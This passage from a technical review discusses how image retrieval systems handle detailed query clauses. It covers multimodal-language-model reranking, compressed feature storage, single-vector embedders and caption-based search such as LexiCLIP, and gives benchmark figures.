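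A missed pivotal clause can considerably limit what a reranker can achieve, because the right image may not reach the shortlist. Suppose a collection contains 200 photographs of a man in a red shirt beside a van, and only 20 of the vans have no lettering. If the dual encoder ignores the clause about text, it will rank these 200 photographs more or less at random. A shortlist of 20 will then include a particular plain van only 10% of the time. It will include at least one plain van about 89% of the time, which is enough if any of them will do. Both figures fall if the mention of text makes the encoder rank lettered vans higher. To avoid this, a system could choose the shortlist using only the affirmative clauses, then give the reranker the full query. The NAES experiments suggest that this could work, since deleting the negated part improved CLIP's retrieval on NegBench.

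Tharwat, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues (2026), in *Indexing Multimodal Language Models for Large-scale Image Retrieval*, studied how to make reranking affordable. Their queries are images instead of texts, and the task is to find other pictures of the same object. A multimodal language model, Qwen2.5-VL, receives the query image, one candidate and an instruction to answer 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is not. The score is the probability of "1":

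$$s=\frac{e^{\mathbf{z}_1\cdot\mathbf{u}}}{e^{\mathbf{z}_0\cdot\mathbf{u}}+e^{\mathbf{z}_1\cdot\mathbf{u}}}$$

The model computes $\mathbf{u}$ from both images and the instruction, so $\mathbf{u}$ can emphasise whatever matters for this query, which CLIP's image vector cannot do. $\mathbf{z}_1$ and $\mathbf{z}_0$ are the model's fixed output vectors for the two digits.

The image encoder's output does not depend on the query, so a system can compute it in advance, but storing it takes a lot of space. An image of 560 by 420 pixels gives 300 vectors of 3,584 numbers each, or about 2 megabytes. A CLIP vector of 512 numbers takes about 1 kilobyte at the same precision. Tharwat and colleagues reduce the storage by replacing every run of 16 numbers with a one-byte code for the most similar of 256 stored patterns. An image then takes about 67 kilobytes, and a million images take 67 gigabytes.

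The language model must still run once per candidate, but with enough time per query, reranking as few as 20 images gave better results than AMES, a smaller model designed for this task. Tharwat and colleagues found that the language model handled small objects, cluttered scenes and partly hidden objects especially well. It might also handle small lettering on a van well, but they did not test text queries.

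### Single vectors from multimodal language models

Another approach avoids the shortlist by using a multimodal language model as a dual encoder, as the Qwen3-VL embedding model does. The text encoding benefits from the language model's much broader training.

However, search systems again summarize each image in a single vector. *SORCE* (2025), a benchmark for finding small objects, notes that these systems extract image features without any information about the query. The vector for an image of a van must therefore already encode any lettering that a later query might mention.

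Tharwat and colleagues report that earlier work found pretrained multimodal language models weak at retrieval when used directly, so developers usually fine-tune them contrastively. The fine-tuning batches may again lack near-identical examples. MM-Embed, one of these models, uses hard negatives during fine-tuning, but its developers still add a pretrained multimodal language model as a reranker.

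Scores for these models differ widely. Wizwand's *Contextual Image Retrieval on VIST* collects results on finding images that fit a story's context. Its values for these models run into the thousands, so they are apparently a hundred times too large. After correction, Recall@1 is 28.6% for LamRA, 25.7% for MM-Embed, 10.0% for E5-V and 0.6% for a large CLIP model. The first three build on multimodal language models, so the choice of model and training matters. The test is less informative about pivotal clauses, because following a story is a different problem from checking one detail.

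### Searching descriptions instead of images

Another option is to turn every image into text in advance and search the texts. Ntinou, Xenos and colleagues (2025) did this in *Vision-Free Retrieval* with a system called LexiCLIP. A multimodal language model first writes a detailed description of each image and then a structured list of its objects and their attributes. A text encoder with 0.3 billion parameters turns both the result and the query into vectors. For the fine-tuned version, they trained the encoder on generated descriptions of 1.5 million images, paired with generated short captions.

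The first three columns below give Recall@1 for finding images. The last two give accuracy at choosing the right caption in SugarCrepe, where guessing scores 50%.

| | Flickr30K (%) | COCO (%) | Urban1k (%) | SugarCrepe, average (%) | SugarCrepe, swapped words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (large) | 67.3 | 37.0 | 51.4 | 71.9 | 61.3 |
| OpenCLIP (2.5 billion parameters) | 79.5 | 51.3 | 81.9 | 81.3 | 68.9 |
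| LexiCLIP, not fine-tuned | 69.5 | 41.7 | 86.9 | 77.4 | 61.6 |
| LexiCLIP, fine-tuned | 79.2 | 52.7 | 97.1 | 84.6 | 75.6 |

LexiCLIP does best on Urban1k, whose long queries resemble the generated descriptions in form. Without fine-tuning, it does no better than CLIP on swapped words. Converting images to text evidently does not solve the binding problem, because the system still compares single vectors. Fine-tuning raises the swapped-word score by 14 points, to match NegCLIP's 75.3%.

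Writing the descriptions takes about 0.2 seconds per image on one graphics processor, or about 56 hours for a million images, but the system does this only once. On Flickr30K, a captioning model with 1 billion parameters worked almost as well as one with 8 billion. Matching text to images in Flickr30K rarely depends on tiny details, though, so this does not show that the smaller model is good enough for pivotal clauses.

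A description can only help with a clause if it mentions the relevant detail. Ntinou and colleagues' descriptions included the exact names of 69% of the objects labelled in COCO. The true share is probably higher, since synonyms did not count. The researchers acknowledge that descriptions of crowded scenes are likely to leave out a good deal, and that the captioning model sometimes describes things that aren't in the image. Omissions are a particular problem for the van query, because if a description mentions no text, the van may be plain or the captioning model may have missed the lettering.

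*VLM-SubtleBench* suggests that a captioning model could easily miss the decisive detail. GPT-5-thinking was asked to describe the difference between two similar images, and a language model judged only 43.0% of its descriptions correct. Some of the others may have named a real difference that the human caption did not mention. But GPT-5-thinking could compare both images, whereas a model that captions images for a search index processes each one with no information about which other candidates it will have to be distinguished from.

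Direct comparisons of the two kinds of index also favour keeping the visual information. *Comparison of Text-Based and Image-Based Retrieval in Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) tested question-answering systems that search either image vectors or written summaries of the images. GPT-5, as judge, preferred the answers based on image vectors 61.2% of the time, though this measures the final answers, not the search itself. *Describe Anything Anywhere At Any Moment* (2025) measured retrieval of particular parts of images. Generated descriptions alone did worse than CLIP, but joining the description's vector to CLIP's image vector did better than CLIP alone. Descriptions may therefore be more useful alongside image vectors than in place of them.
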